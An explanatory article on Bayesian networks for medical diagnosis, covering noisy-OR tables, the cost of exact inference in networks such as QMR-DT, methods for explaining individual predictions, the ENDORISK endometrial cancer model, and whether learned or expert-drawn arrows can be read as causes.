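P(node | all other nodes) = P(node | its Markov blanket)

The Markov blanket of bronchitis contains smoking (its parent), shortness of breath (its child) and "tuberculosis or cancer" (the child's other parent). The child's other parents are included because they can explain the node away (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020, *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*). A smoker who is short of breath has a 92.3% probability of bronchitis if the doctor has ruled out tuberculosis and cancer, but only 65.9% if the patient has one of them. Once these three facts are known, the X-ray and the travel history don't change the probability of bronchitis.

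### Keeping the tables small

A node with *n* yes-or-no parents needs 2ⁿ entries in its table. Shortness of breath has two parents, so it needs four entries, but a symptom with 20 possible causes would need more than a million. No expert could supply that many, and few hospitals have seen enough patients to estimate them.

Most large medical networks avoid this with a rule called noisy-OR. Rotmensch, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records*, explain it with fever. In a world without noise, anyone with flu or mononucleosis would have a fever. In reality each disease sometimes fails to cause one, and some people have a fever for another reason, which the rule covers with a "leak" probability. If *q*₀ is the leak and *qⱼ* is the probability that disease *j* alone causes the symptom, then

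P(symptom absent | diseases) = (1 − *q*₀) × the product of (1 − *qⱼ*) over the diseases that are present

Suppose flu causes a fever in 80% of cases and mononucleosis in 60%, with a leak of 2%. A patient with both has no fever only if neither disease causes one and nothing else does. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.98 ≈ 0.08, so the probability of fever is about 92%. With 20 diseases, the expert needs to supply 21 numbers instead of about a million. Apart from the leak, each number is how often a particular disease causes the symptom, which a doctor can understand.

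The noisy-OR rule assumes that diseases act independently, so that flu is no more or less likely to cause a fever because the patient also has mononucleosis. The chest clinic table for shortness of breath nearly fits this assumption. It gives the symptom a probability of 10% with neither cause and 70% or 80% with one, depending on which. From these figures, noisy-OR would predict 93.3% with both causes, and the published figure is 90%. The rule would be badly wrong for a symptom that appears only when two conditions occur together.

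QMR-DT, which researchers at Stanford built in the late 1980s, shows how much noisy-OR can reduce the number of probabilities a large network needs. It is a probabilistic version of Quick Medical Reference, a diagnostic program for internal medicine. *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), a paper from 1990, reports that it has 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows from diseases to findings. Noisy-OR requires one number per arrow, a leak for each finding and a prior probability for each disease, or about 45,000 numbers in total. In the slightly larger version used in *Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max* (2013), some findings have as many as 150 parents. An ordinary table for one such finding would need about 10⁴⁵ entries.

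Even 45,000 numbers are too many for a doctor to review, although they can look up the few that concern one patient. The number of nodes in a network is a poor guide to how many numbers there are to review. In bnlearn's collection, HEPAR2, a network for liver disease, has 70 nodes and 1,453 numbers, while PATHFINDER, a network for diseases of the lymph nodes, has 109 nodes and 72,079 numbers. Each number in PATHFINDER has a label, and reading them all at one per second would take 20 hours, compared with about 127 years for the weights of MedGemma 1.5.

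A labelled number is easier to question but can still be wrong. By 1990, QMR's developers had spent more than 25 person-years on its knowledge base. In the published discussion of Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's paper, the statistician Frank Critchley calculated that even a 25-node network for muscle disease needed 1,161 independent numbers. He worried that unreliable inputs would produce precise-looking answers, such as 0.78653, that naive users would not challenge.

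A. R. Thatcher pointed out in the same discussion that all the probabilities must refer to patients who come to the clinic, because the 5.5% risk of lung cancer would be far too high for the general population. Thatcher suggested using hospital records instead of experts. The clinic could look up all past patients with the same findings and count how many had tuberculosis. This method needs no assumptions about independence, but it works only if enough past patients match, and the number of matches falls quickly as the doctor adds findings.

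Later developers combined both kinds of source. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, by Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020), describes a network from their company, Babylon Health, which gave patients possible diagnoses and advice on where to seek care. The network has three layers, with arrows from risk factors to diseases and from diseases to symptoms, and uses noisy-OR. The prior probabilities of diseases come largely from published statistics for each region, age group and sex, and medical experts estimated how often each disease causes each symptom. The company could therefore adapt the network to another country by replacing only the priors. This assumes that a disease causes the same symptoms everywhere, an assumption a local doctor can judge one disease at a time.

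QMR-DT also assumes that diseases occur independently of each other and that findings are independent once the diseases are known. In *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, first presented in 1989, Heckerman (2013) admits that these assumptions are often false. Some diseases cause others, many come in degrees of severity, and some findings cause diseases (a history of alcoholism tends to lead to cirrhosis). Rotmensch and colleagues add that patients in an emergency department tend to have few diseases, so the presence of one typically lowers the probability of others. This looks like explaining away, with the hospital visit as the common effect. Once a doctor has found one disease that explains the visit, there is less reason to expect a second.

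### Why large networks are hard to calculate

Software for small networks avoids building the full table of combinations by summing over one variable at a time. The hand calculation for the chest clinic did the same when it averaged over smoking to get 5.5%, after which smoking was no longer needed. Højsgaard shows that, with a good order of steps, the software never handles more than three of the eight variables together, so its largest table has 8 entries instead of 256.

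This approach fails when many diseases share many findings. Jaakkola and Jordan (2011) tested QMR-DT on a set of difficult teaching cases in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, first published in 1999. In the median case, the largest group of variables that general-purpose software would have to process together had about 150 members, which is too many for the software to handle.

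Heckerman had found a faster method, Quickscore, which exploits the noisy-OR rule. Under that rule, the probability that a finding is absent is a simple product with one factor per disease, so absent findings are easy to process. Present findings are harder. For two of them,

P(both present) = 1 − P(first absent) − P(second absent) + P(both absent)

Each term on the right is easy to compute, but the number of terms doubles with each further finding, from 4 for two findings to 8 for three and 512 for nine. A Macintosh II computer of the time could typically process nine present findings in under a minute. The teaching cases that Jaakkola and Jordan used had a median of 36 present findings, which requires about 69 billion terms. They estimated that Quickscore would take an average of 50 years per case on their computers. Computers are now much faster, but doubling the speed allows only one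 more finding in the same time.

Other exact methods share Quickscore's difficulty. Gregory Cooper proved that exact calculation in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Calculations on large networks are therefore usually approximate. One approach is to simulate many patients from the tables and count how many of those who fit the findings have each disease. Jaakkola and Jordan instead replaced the terms that make exact calculation slow with simpler ones that bound the true value from above or below. The Babylon network also used approximate calculation.

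A doctor who uses such a network can still read its tables and see which diseases could account for a finding, but can no longer reproduce the probability by hand. The doctor has to trust that the approximation is close, though engineers can test this on cases small enough to solve exactly. *Masking schemes for universal marginalisers* (2020) studies neural networks that learn to estimate the answers a Bayesian network would give. A universal marginaliser is fast, but if it gives a wrong probability for an unusual patient, the doctor can't find the reason in the Bayesian network's tables. The claim that clinicians can check a graph's reasons is therefore strongest for networks small enough to calculate exactly.

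### Knowledge graphs and graph neural networks

The arguments for Bayesian networks do not automatically apply to other models in medicine that are called graphs. A knowledge graph, for example, stores facts as links between named things, such as "malaria causes fever". It is easy to read, but in its basic form it contains no probabilities, so a doctor cannot use it to estimate how likely malaria is in a patient with a fever.

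Rotmensch and colleagues showed that a Bayesian network can be turned into a knowledge graph. They used 273,174 emergency department records to learn a noisy-OR network of 156 diseases and 491 symptoms, then ranked its links by the probability that the disease causes the symptom. Physicians judged 85% of the suggested links correct at a setting that recovered 60% of the known ones. Each link in the knowledge graph still has a clear meaning, but without the diseases' prior probabilities, the links are not enough to calculate a patient's risk. For example, a rare disease that always causes a fever would have a stronger link to fever than flu does, even though flu is the more likely explanation.

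Some knowledge graphs have weights that look like probabilities but are not. *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (Das, 2026) describes one for dengue, malaria and influenza that does not learn from patients' diagnoses. It encodes medical knowledge on fixed scales, giving a "critical" finding an importance of 1 and a "minor" one 0.25. The program combines these weights with how well the patient matches the textbook picture, and Das states that the resulting ranking is not a calibrated probability. A doctor can see every weight, but there is no way to check whether 0.25 is right, whereas anyone with enough records can check whether 5% of travellers have tuberculosis. The program decides who has the disease by dividing all patients in a dataset into two clusters, so the same patient could get a different answer in a different dataset.

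In *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026) add a record of which facts and rules led to each recommendation. They carefully distinguish a test that nobody has done from one that does not support the disease. When they deliberately blurred such distinctions for 30 patients, each assessed for three diseases, the recommended actions changed in 20 of the 90 assessments, and 10 calls for urgent review disappeared. A Bayesian network makes this distinction without extra rules. In the chest clinic example, the risk of lung cancer is 5.5% if the patient has had no X-ray and about 0.1% if the X-ray is normal.

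A graph neural network is a deep network that takes a graph as input. It gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly updates the list by combining it with its neighbours' lists, using learned weights. *Beyond Traditional Diagnostics* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to predict diseases from patients' own descriptions of their symptoms. A language model first extracts a knowledge graph from descriptions of diseases, and the graph neural network turns each disease into a list of numbers. A second network turns the patient's words into another list, and the program predicts the disease whose list is most similar to the patient's. A language model then writes an explanation based on the patient's description and the relevant part of the knowledge graph.

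The model made its prediction by comparing two lists of unlabelled numbers, even though the explanation may show a readable link between a symptom and a disease. The explanation is therefore post hoc, and a doctor would have to test its faithfulness, as with any other deep network.

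## How a network explains one patient's prediction

A doctor can understand every table in a Bayesian network and still not see why it gives a patient a particular risk. In the chest clinic network, a "yes" at a parent never makes a "yes" at its child less likely. Yet for a patient with an abnormal X-ray, learning of recent travel to Asia lowers the estimated risk of lung cancer from 48.9% to 37.1%. Working out why takes some arithmetic, even though the network has only eight nodes.

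People often have trouble understanding Bayesian networks, despite their reputation for transparency, according to *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds that even experts cannot foresee how a finding will affect a distant node through a long series of tables. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) attributes the difficulty to probability theory, which is less familiar to most people than the expert reasoning that rule-based programs such as MYCIN imitated. Lacave and Díez concluded that Bayesian networks need explanation methods even more than those programs did.

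### Evidence, model and reasoning

Lacave and Díez distinguish three things that a method can explain: the evidence, the model and the reasoning.

Explaining the evidence means finding the values of the unobserved variables that best account for the findings, usually by looking for the most probable combination. For a patient with an abnormal X-ray and recent travel to Asia, the most probable combination is that the patient smokes and has lung cancer, bronchitis and shortness of breath but not tuberculosis. Its probability is 17.3%, and no other combination exceeds about 10%. A doctor who took this combination as a diagnosis would be misled, because the patient's risk of lung cancer is only 37.1%. The other 62.9% is spread over many combinations without lung cancer, each with a probability below 17.3%.

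An explanation of the model presents the graph and its tables in a readable form. Elvira, a program from several Spanish universities, colours each arrow according to whether the parent makes the child more or less likely, and developers used it to find errors in a network for liver disease. The colours help people check a network before using it, but in the chest clinic network they would show no negative arrows and would not explain the puzzling effect of travel.

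An explanation of the reasoning describes how one patient's findings led to one probability. It can also cover why the network did not produce the result the doctor expected, or how different findings would have changed the result. Of the three kinds of explanation, this is the most useful to a clinician trying to spot a wrong prediction.

### The weight of evidence

One way to measure how much a finding matters is its weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *H* and a finding *E*,

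W(*H* : *E*) = log [ P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*) ]

The fraction is a likelihood ratio, which compares how often the finding occurs when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The statistician I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In his historical survey *Weight of Evidence*, he says Turing named the unit of weight the ban after Banbury, the town where a printer produced the codebreakers' stationery. With logarithms to base 10, a likelihood ratio of 10 has a weight of one ban, or ten decibans. Good thought a deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive.

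Weights are convenient because they add up. If the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, then

log of the initial odds + weight of evidence = log of the final odds

An abnormal X-ray occurs in 98% of the clinic's patients with lung cancer and 6.0% of those without it. The ratio is 16.4, so the X-ray contributes 12.2 decibans of evidence for cancer. Learning about the travel then multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.62, which contributes −2.1 decibans. The total is 10.1 decibans in favour of cancer.

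If the doctor enters the patient's travel first, it gets zero weight, and the X-ray then gets the full 10.1 decibans. Lacave and Díez point out that the weights depend on this order in a program that displays them as the user enters findings. Two doctors who enter the same patient's findings in different orders could get the same risk but different explanations for it.

### Removing one finding at a time

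One way around this is to start from the complete set of findings and ask what would change if one were missing, as a program called INSITE did in the early 1990s. GLADYS, an older program for indigestion, displayed a table of the factors for and against its conclusion, according to *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference*. Kyrimi and colleagues' 2020 paper on incremental explanation extended INSITE's approach to networks that include continuous variables, such as blood pressure, and removed the need for the user to make any choices.

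The method first removes each finding in turn and measures how far the probabilities of the target (here, lung cancer) move. It uses the Hellinger distance, which for two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* is

D(*p*, *q*) = √[ ½ Σ (√*pᵢ* − √*qᵢ*)² ]

The distance runs from 0 for identical probability distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A change near certainty counts more than the same change in the middle of the scale, so a move from 90% to 91% counts about 1.7 times as much as one from 50% to 51%. INSITE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can become infinite when a probability is zero.

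For the patient with both findings, removing the X-ray takes the risk of cancer from 37.1% to 5.5%:

D = √[ ½ (√0.371 − √0.055)² + ½ (√0.629 − √0.945)² ] = 0.294

Removing the travel takes the risk to 48.9%, a distance of only 0.084.

The program then applies a threshold to avoid listing trivial findings. The threshold is the distance from the patient's risk to a point between that risk and the average risk. The program starts with the halfway point, which in this example is a risk of 21.3% and gives a threshold of 0.124. If fewer than half of the findings pass, it moves the point closer to the patient's risk and checks the findings again.

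The X-ray passes at the first attempt. The program then has one of the two findings, which is half, so it stops and leaves out the travel, the finding that most needs explaining. To include the travel, the program would have to use a point only 30% of the way back. The rest of this example assumes a threshold that low.

Next, the program sorts the findings by whether they support or conflict with the change in risk. Together, the two findings raised the risk from 5.5% to 37.1%. The X-ray supports this change because removing it lowers the risk, while the travel conflicts with it because removing it raises the risk. When a target has more than two values, such as mild, moderate and severe injury, the results can be mixed, and the program then reports that a finding "partially" supports the change.

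So far, the method has not used the graph. The same test works on any model that can run with inputs missing. Like the Shapley values, it does not explain to the doctor why travel counts as evidence against cancer.

The second level of the explanation lists the unobserved variables through which the information flows. The program begins with the target's Markov blanket, then discards any node that the doctor has observed or that is not on an active trail from an important finding. The Markov blanket of lung cancer contains smoking, tuberculosis and "tuberculosis or cancer". The program discards smoking because it is not on an active trail from either finding to lung cancer. At the third level, the program repeats the removal test on the remaining nodes.

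| Probability of | Neither finding | Both findings | X-ray removed | Travel removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 5.5% | 37.1% | 5.5% | 48.9% |
| Tuberculosis | 1.0% | 33.8% | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Tuberculosis or cancer | 6.5% | 69.1% | 10.2% | 57.6% |

The last column shows that without the travel, tuberculosis would have a probability of 9.2% instead of 33.8%. The travel therefore counts strongly for tuberculosis as well as against cancer, which the Shapley values could not show. A doctor who knows that either disease can cause the abnormal X-ray can see why the travel matters. The doctor has to make that inference, because the method lists the changes in probability without showing that one disease explains the other away.

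Shapley values can be calculated for tuberculosis as well as for cancer, but only because the network has a node for tuberculosis. An ordinary deep network trained to predict lung cancer has no such node.

### An injured patient

Kyrimi and colleagues tried the method on a network that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, within ten minutes of an injured patient's arrival at hospital. The program's output for one patient gives a risk of 11%, described as a 14% increase over the average patient in the trauma unit.

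Three findings that support the higher risk are labelled "very important": at least 500 ml of fluids before arrival, a very low score on a consciousness scale, and blood in the chest. The high energy of the injury also supports it. A systolic blood pressure of 168, a lactate of 0.9 and the absence of a long-bone fracture count against it.

The three findings are labelled "very important" because removing any one of them would change the estimate more than removing all the patient's findings together. This can happen because the reassuring findings lower the estimate. If the program ignored the blood in the chest but kept the good blood pressure and lactate, its estimate would fall well below the average. A finding can therefore be "very important" without producing a high risk. Here the risk is 11%, a relative increase of 14%, which implies an average just below 10%.

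The second level lists two unobserved variables, perfusion (the supply of oxygen to the tissues) and injury severity. Perfusion has a 95% probability of being normal, and the injury has a 49% probability of being severe, more than three times the average. This is probably the most useful part of the explanation, because it describes a badly injured patient with normal circulation, and a doctor can compare that description with the actual patient. Clinicians who tried the system preferred the short first level to the wordy third one.

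### Findings that the method misses

Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can overlook an influential finding. Suppose a complication occurs only if two causes are both present, and a patient has one of them but not the other. The probability of the complication is zero, and it stays zero if the program removes the cause that is present. That finding therefore has an impact of zero and does not appear in the explanation, even though it would have raised the risk if considered on its own.

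The opposite arrangement, where either cause is enough, creates a similar problem. If a chest clinic patient has confirmed tuberculosis and confirmed lung cancer, the network's probability of an abnormal X-ray rises from 11% to 98%. Removing either disease leaves it at 98%, so the program would identify no important findings to explain the rise of 87 percentage points. Tests of language models' stated reasons ran into the same difficulty when several clues in a question pointed to one answer. The Shapley value works better for the clinic patient, giving each disease 43.5 points.

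The program could instead add each finding on its own to an empty record, as BANTER, a program for teaching medical diagnosis, did. This method would detect the influence of both diseases on the X-ray, but it would miss the effect of travel on lung cancer, which appears only once the doctor knows the X-ray result. Testing every subset of the findings would catch all these cases, but 20 findings have more than a million subsets. Kyrimi and colleagues chose speed because they wanted a method that doctors could use under time pressure. For the same reason, their program looks for intermediate variables only in the Markov blanket, so in a large network it can miss important steps further from the target.

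Nyberg and colleagues handle interactions by showing a finding's contribution both with and without the findings that alter it. Travel's contribution to the probability of lung cancer, for example, would be zero without the X-ray and −11.8 points with it. The researchers also measure what individual arrows contribute. In one invented example, learning that someone uses a certain sunscreen raises the probability of a skin disease by 28 points. The sunscreen itself lowers the probability by 4 points, but people who use it have probably visited a beach that causes the disease, which adds 32 points. A single bar of +28 would hide this, and someone might blame the sunscreen. People who saw such explanations answered several kinds of question about a network better than people who saw only the standard display. Nyberg and colleagues say their approach suits only small networks.

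### Arguments in words

Another approach is to write out the route from the findings to the prediction. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) does this for a chest clinic patient with an abnormal X-ray, bronchitis and no tuberculosis. One argument runs from the X-ray to a lung disease and, with tuberculosis ruled out, to lung cancer. A second runs from bronchitis to smoking to lung cancer, and its last step is labeled "weak". Because the arguments are presented separately, the doctor can accept one and doubt the other.

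Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) developed the method further in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*. A factor argument is a route, or several joined routes, along which information passes from findings to the target. At each table on the route, the program calculates how much the incoming information changes the probabilities of the next node. The strength of the whole argument is the logarithm of its effect on the target's odds. The program ranks the arguments by strength and fills in sentence templates, using words such as "weakly", "moderately" and "strongly" to describe the size of each change.

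The program must also decide whether to present two findings separately or together. It multiplies their separate effects and compares the result with their joint effect. For example, a complication might need two causes, each present in half of all patients. If it occurs in 25% of patients, its odds are 1 to 3. Learning that a patient has one cause triples the odds to 1 to 1. If the causes acted independently, learning about both would multiply the original odds by nine, giving 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. The true probability is 100%, so the program presents the two causes as a single argument. Removing findings one at a time can fail to explain a prediction when findings interact this way.

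The wording can still mislead. For a patient with an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis, one version of the text describes the absence of tuberculosis as making lung cancer "strongly more certain". In the exact calculation, ruling out tuberculosis raises the risk of cancer only from 48.9% to 53.3%, because tuberculosis was already unlikely. That is at most a weak change on the program's own scale. "Strongly" would fairly describe the combined effect of the two findings, which raise the risk from 5.5% to 53.3%.

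Tests on seven networks with 5 to 37 nodes point to the same fault. Sevilla and colleagues chose findings and targets at random and compared the probabilities implied by the arguments with those from a standard algorithm. The average error for each network was between 7 and 14 percentage points, and the arguments tended to overstate the strength of the evidence. The two sets still ranked cases very similarly, with correlations of at least 0.92. The number of possible routes grows so quickly that they recommend the method only for networks of around 20 nodes. Readers, most of them new to Bayesian networks, preferred the method's written explanations to those of Kyrimi and colleagues.

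These texts are post hoc explanations, even though the model behind them is readable. A separate program chooses what to mention and how to phrase it, and it can get the emphasis wrong. A doctor who doubts the word "strongly" can check it by deleting one finding and seeing how a named probability changes, which is simpler than designing an experiment to test a heat map. This check requires access to the network and enough time to use it.

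Language models could replace the templates with more natural prose, but Nyberg and colleagues warn that these models might misrepresent the network's inferences. *MoBayes* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that limits this risk. The language model extracts findings from what the patient says and phrases the system's questions, while a Bayesian module updates the probabilities, selects the question expected to be most informative and determines when to stop. The language model could still misinterpret the patient and put a wrong finding into the calculation.

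### A network for endometrial cancer

Surgeons treating cancer of the womb lining need to know before an operation whether the disease has spread to the lymph nodes. ENDORISK, a Bayesian network with 18 nodes, uses clinical details, tissue samples and biomarkers to estimate the probability of spread. With no findings entered, the estimate is about 9%.

In *Explaining Bayesian networks*, Verhoeve, Bueno and Reijnen (2024) applied the method of Kyrimi and colleagues to two simulated patients. They report one in detail, a high-risk patient whose probability of spread they give as 76% in one place and 70% in another. The program lists the important findings and the changes in the nodes directly connected to spread. A second, counterfactual explanation shows that the probability would have been 10% if a cell sample had contained no atypical cells.

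Clinicians involved in developing the network asked how far they could rely on the probability, which neither explanation shows. Bolt, Berghuis and colleagues, in *Bayesian Networks in Medicine*, explored ways to measure this with a simplified network whose tables they estimated from 328 patients. A table entry is less certain when it rests on fewer patients, and their method combines these uncertainties into a range around the prediction. One set of findings gave a 2% probability of spread, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 4.1%, and another gave 66%, with an interval from 38.8% to 87.8%. If the treatment threshold were 15%, the first interval would lie entirely below it and the second entirely above it, so even the second patient's much wider interval would not change the decision.

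An interval describes uncertainty about the current estimate, given the tests already done. Bolt and colleagues noticed that people could misread its upper end as the highest risk that further tests might reveal, so they suggest a separate display that fills in each missing test with each possible result and shows the new probability. For a patient with an estimated risk of 8% and two tests outstanding, the display showed that one test could change the estimate much more than the other, which could help a doctor choose what to order next.

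Hospitals are now testing whether using the network improves daily care. Radboud University Medical Center's registry entry, *Individualised Endometrial Cancer Risk Stratification by Bayesian Prediction Model (ENDORISK)*, describes a study of 735 participants that started in October 2025.

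## When the arrows can be read as causes

A Bayesian network can show why it gives a patient with endometrial cancer a high probability of spread without showing what makes the cancer spread. A clinician choosing a treatment needs to know about the cancer itself. The claim that clinicians can check a graph's reasons is strongest if its arrows show what causes what in the patient. Agard and colleagues encourage this causal reading by describing expert-built sepsis networks as based on scientifically proven causal relationships. Whether this reading is justified depends on where the arrows came from.

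### Seeing and intervening

In the chest clinic network, 5.5% of all patients have lung cancer, compared with 7.0% of those with bronchitis, who are more likely to smoke. If a virus gave every patient bronchitis, they would smoke no more than before, so 5.5% would still have lung cancer.

Judea Pearl's notation separates the two cases:

P(cancer | bronchitis) = 7.0%

P(cancer | do(bronchitis)) = 5.5%

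The risk when a doctor sees that a patient has bronchitis can differ from the risk when something from outside causes the bronchitis. To calculate the second risk, the software deletes every arrow into bronchitis, sets its value to "yes" and leaves the other tables unchanged. Only a network whose arrows stand for causes supports this calculation. Butz, Hommersom and colleagues call this a causal Bayesian network in *One counterfactual does not make an explanation*.

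Diagnosis can rely on observed associations, but treatment and prevention are interventions, so choosing them requires knowing what effect they would have. The German cardiologist who worried that a counterfactual explanation might prompt a needless transfusion was concerned that someone would mistake an association for the effect of an intervention.

### Different arrows, same data

Patient records can't always be used to tell which way an arrow should point. The network explains the link between bronchitis and lung cancer by making smoking a cause of both. The arrows could instead run from bronchitis to smoking and from smoking to cancer. In that version, 45% of patients have bronchitis, and 66.7% of them smoke, compared with 36.4% of the other patients. The cancer table stays the same. Both versions give the same probability for every combination of the three variables, so even an unlimited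 number of patient records couldn't be used to tell which is right.

| Arrows | Risk of cancer when a patient has bronchitis | Risk of cancer when something brings bronchitis about |
|---|---|---|
| bronchitis ← smoking → cancer | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| bronchitis → smoking → cancer | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| bronchitis ← smoking ← cancer | 7.0% | 5.5% |

All three graphs imply that bronchitis and cancer are dependent, but become independent once the doctor knows whether the patient smokes. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. They can fit any set of records equally well and make the same predictions, but they can imply different effects for the same intervention.

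A graph in which bronchitis and cancer both point to smoking is not equivalent to these, because it implies that the two diseases are independent until the doctor learns about smoking. The records would contradict this. Converging arrows can therefore be detected from data. In the full chest clinic network, perfect data would determine the directions of five of the eight arrows. The directions of the other three, between travel and tuberculosis, smoking and cancer, and smoking and bronchitis, would remain unknown, and these arrows matter most for prevention.

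A doctor can easily settle these three, because the smoking starts decades before the tumour appears. It is much harder to tell which of two blood values affects the other.

### How a program searches for a graph

Three nodes allow 25 graphs without loops, and eight nodes allow about 780 billion. A program that learns the structure from data can't try them all for a network of realistic size, so it usually searches step by step. Kitson and Constantinou (2025), in *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms*, describe a common method called hill-climbing. It starts with no arrows, then repeatedly adds, removes or reverses whichever arrow improves the score most, until no change helps. A typical score is

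score = log-likelihood of the data − ½ log(*N*) × *F*

where *N* is the number of patients and *F* is the number of probabilities that the tables need. The second term penalises complicated graphs.

Equivalent graphs get the same score, so the two possible directions of an arrow often tie. Some widely used software breaks the tie by the order of the columns in the data file. Kitson and Constantinou demonstrate the effect by learning the chest clinic network from 10,000 simulated patients, with the columns in alphabetical order. The first arrow, from bronchitis to shortness of breath, happened to be right. The second, from "tuberculosis or cancer" to lung cancer, was backwards. This mistake led the program to reverse the tuberculosis arrow too, and to add an arrow from lung cancer to tuberculosis that doesn't exist in the true network. A different column order would have prevented all three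 errors.

*The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2022) found that column order typically affected the accuracy of hill-climbing more than the number of patients did. Kitson and Constantinou's program removes this dependence by working out an order from the data. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of learned links that are correct with the share of true links found, and equals 1 for a perfect result. Across 17 networks, the average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.50. The simulated data had no hidden variables, missing values or measurement errors, so hospital records should be harder.

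### Asking experts

The alternative is to ask people who know the disease. Hill, Joyner and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support*, did this for rare but dangerous causes of low back pain, for which they had no suitable dataset. They recruited 16 clinical experts, who chose the variables and sorted them into risk factors, possible conditions, and signs and symptoms. The experts then rated the relationship between each pair of variables from 0 (none) to 3 (strong), first alone and then in a workshop. A pair got an arrow if the median rating was high and the ratings were close together. Finally, the experts estimated probabilities online. Half of the experts missed a deadline in the second stage and were excluded, and only seven attended the last workshop.

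The resulting network has 38 variables, with arrows from risk factors to conditions and from conditions to symptoms. Hill and colleagues describe the arrows as causal. However, the three categories determined the direction of the arrows, and the grids collected answers about how strong a relationship was, not about whether one thing caused the other.

Five other spinal experts reviewed the graph. Their agreement with the original group was almost perfect for nine of the 11 conditions and other judgements in the middle layer, with scores of at least 0.85 out of 1. For fractures, the score was only 0.34. The original experts had linked fractures to bladder and bowel disturbance and to numbness in the saddle area, which a published international framework does not list as signs of a fracture. They had also left out links that the framework does include, such as a history of cancer. Workshop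 recordings showed that they had discussed the difference between fractures from injury and fractures from diseased bone, but the graph did not include this distinction.

The network also did worse on fractures when tested on published and real cases. Its AUC was 0.70 for fractures, compared with 0.96 for cauda equina syndrome, a compression of the nerves at the base of the spine. The reviewers largely agreed with the arrows for infection, but the AUC there was only 0.60, so their agreement did not guarantee good predictions.

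Reviewers found these faults because they could object to particular arrows. This advantage of a graph depends on having reviewers who did not draw the graph.

### How stable learned clinical graphs are

*Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus* (Zahoor, Constantinou and colleagues, 2025) compared a reference graph with graphs learned from the records of 1,808 women at an Irish maternity hospital. The language model GPT-4 drafted the reference graph, and the researchers revised it with two clinical specialists, using published research. They ran 20 structure-learning programs on the records. The best F1 against the reference graph was 0.16, and two programs recovered none of its arrows. This comparison cannot show whether the reference graph or the learned graphs were wrong, but the programs also disagreed with one another.

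Zahoor and colleagues combined the 20 results by keeping the arrows that at least four programs had found. The two most common ran from the baby's abdominal circumference to its growth (17 programs) and from smoking to the number of cigarettes per day (16). A doctor would learn little from either. The arrow from birth weight to admission to neonatal intensive care, which ten programs found, was more useful. Four programs found an arrow from birth weight to pregnancy complications, a category that includes pre-eclampsia, which doctors diagnose before the baby is born. When a program left the direction of some arrows open, the researchers chose one of the equivalent graphs at random.

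Resampling is another way to test stability. The software draws many new datasets from the original patients, repeating some and omitting others, and learns a graph from each. In *Identifying contributing-factor configurations in reported bed falls*, five arrows each appeared in 51% to 81.5% of the graphs, and each of the remaining arrows appeared in fewer than 10%.

A link can be stable even when its direction is not. *Food inflation, nutrition behavior, food insecurity, and anxiety*, a survey of Turkish adults, kept a link if at least 85% of the resampled graphs contained it in either direction. But it accepted a direction that as few as half of those graphs supported, which is no better than chance. *Co-Occurrence Patterns of Symptom and Functional Burden Associated with Tofacitinib and Upadacitinib* is more careful. It applies a Bayesian network to reports of side effects of two arthritis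 drugs, and interprets the links but not their directions, because the reports don't record which side effect came first.

Good predictions don't show that the arrows are right. *Lung Cancer Detection Using Bayesian Networks* (Henriksen, Van Daalen and colleagues, 2025) compares a graph drawn by three clinicians with graphs learned by a program, using data from 9,940 Danish patients. The clinicians drew arrows between age, sex or smoking and several blood tests that the program left out, while the program linked blood tests that the clinicians had left unconnected. With no values deliberately removed, the learned graphs reached an AUC of 0.756 and the clinicians' graph reached 0.735 or 0.748, depending on how the researchers grouped the blood values. The confidence intervals overlapped. The clinicians' graph and the learned graphs can't both be right about causes, though a hospital that wanted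 only a risk estimate could use any of them.

### Hidden variables and hospital patients

Most structure-learning programs assume that the data include every common cause of the variables they contain. Suppose the chest clinic had never recorded smoking. Lung cancer would still be more common among patients with bronchitis (7.0%) than among the rest (4.3%), and with enough patients a program would draw an arrow between the two diseases. If the arrow pointed from bronchitis to cancer, a doctor who read it as causal would expect preventing all bronchitis to lower the cancer rate from 5.5% to 4.3%, but the rate would not change. Resampling would not expose the error, because smoking would be missing from every sample.

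The Irish study contains a likely example of this problem. Women who managed their diabetes by diet alone were less likely to have raised fasting glucose after the birth than women who also needed drugs. Zahoor and colleagues attribute this to milder disease in the diet group rather than to the diet. They asked clinicians to help select the variables so that fewer common causes would be missing, but acknowledge that some may still be missing.

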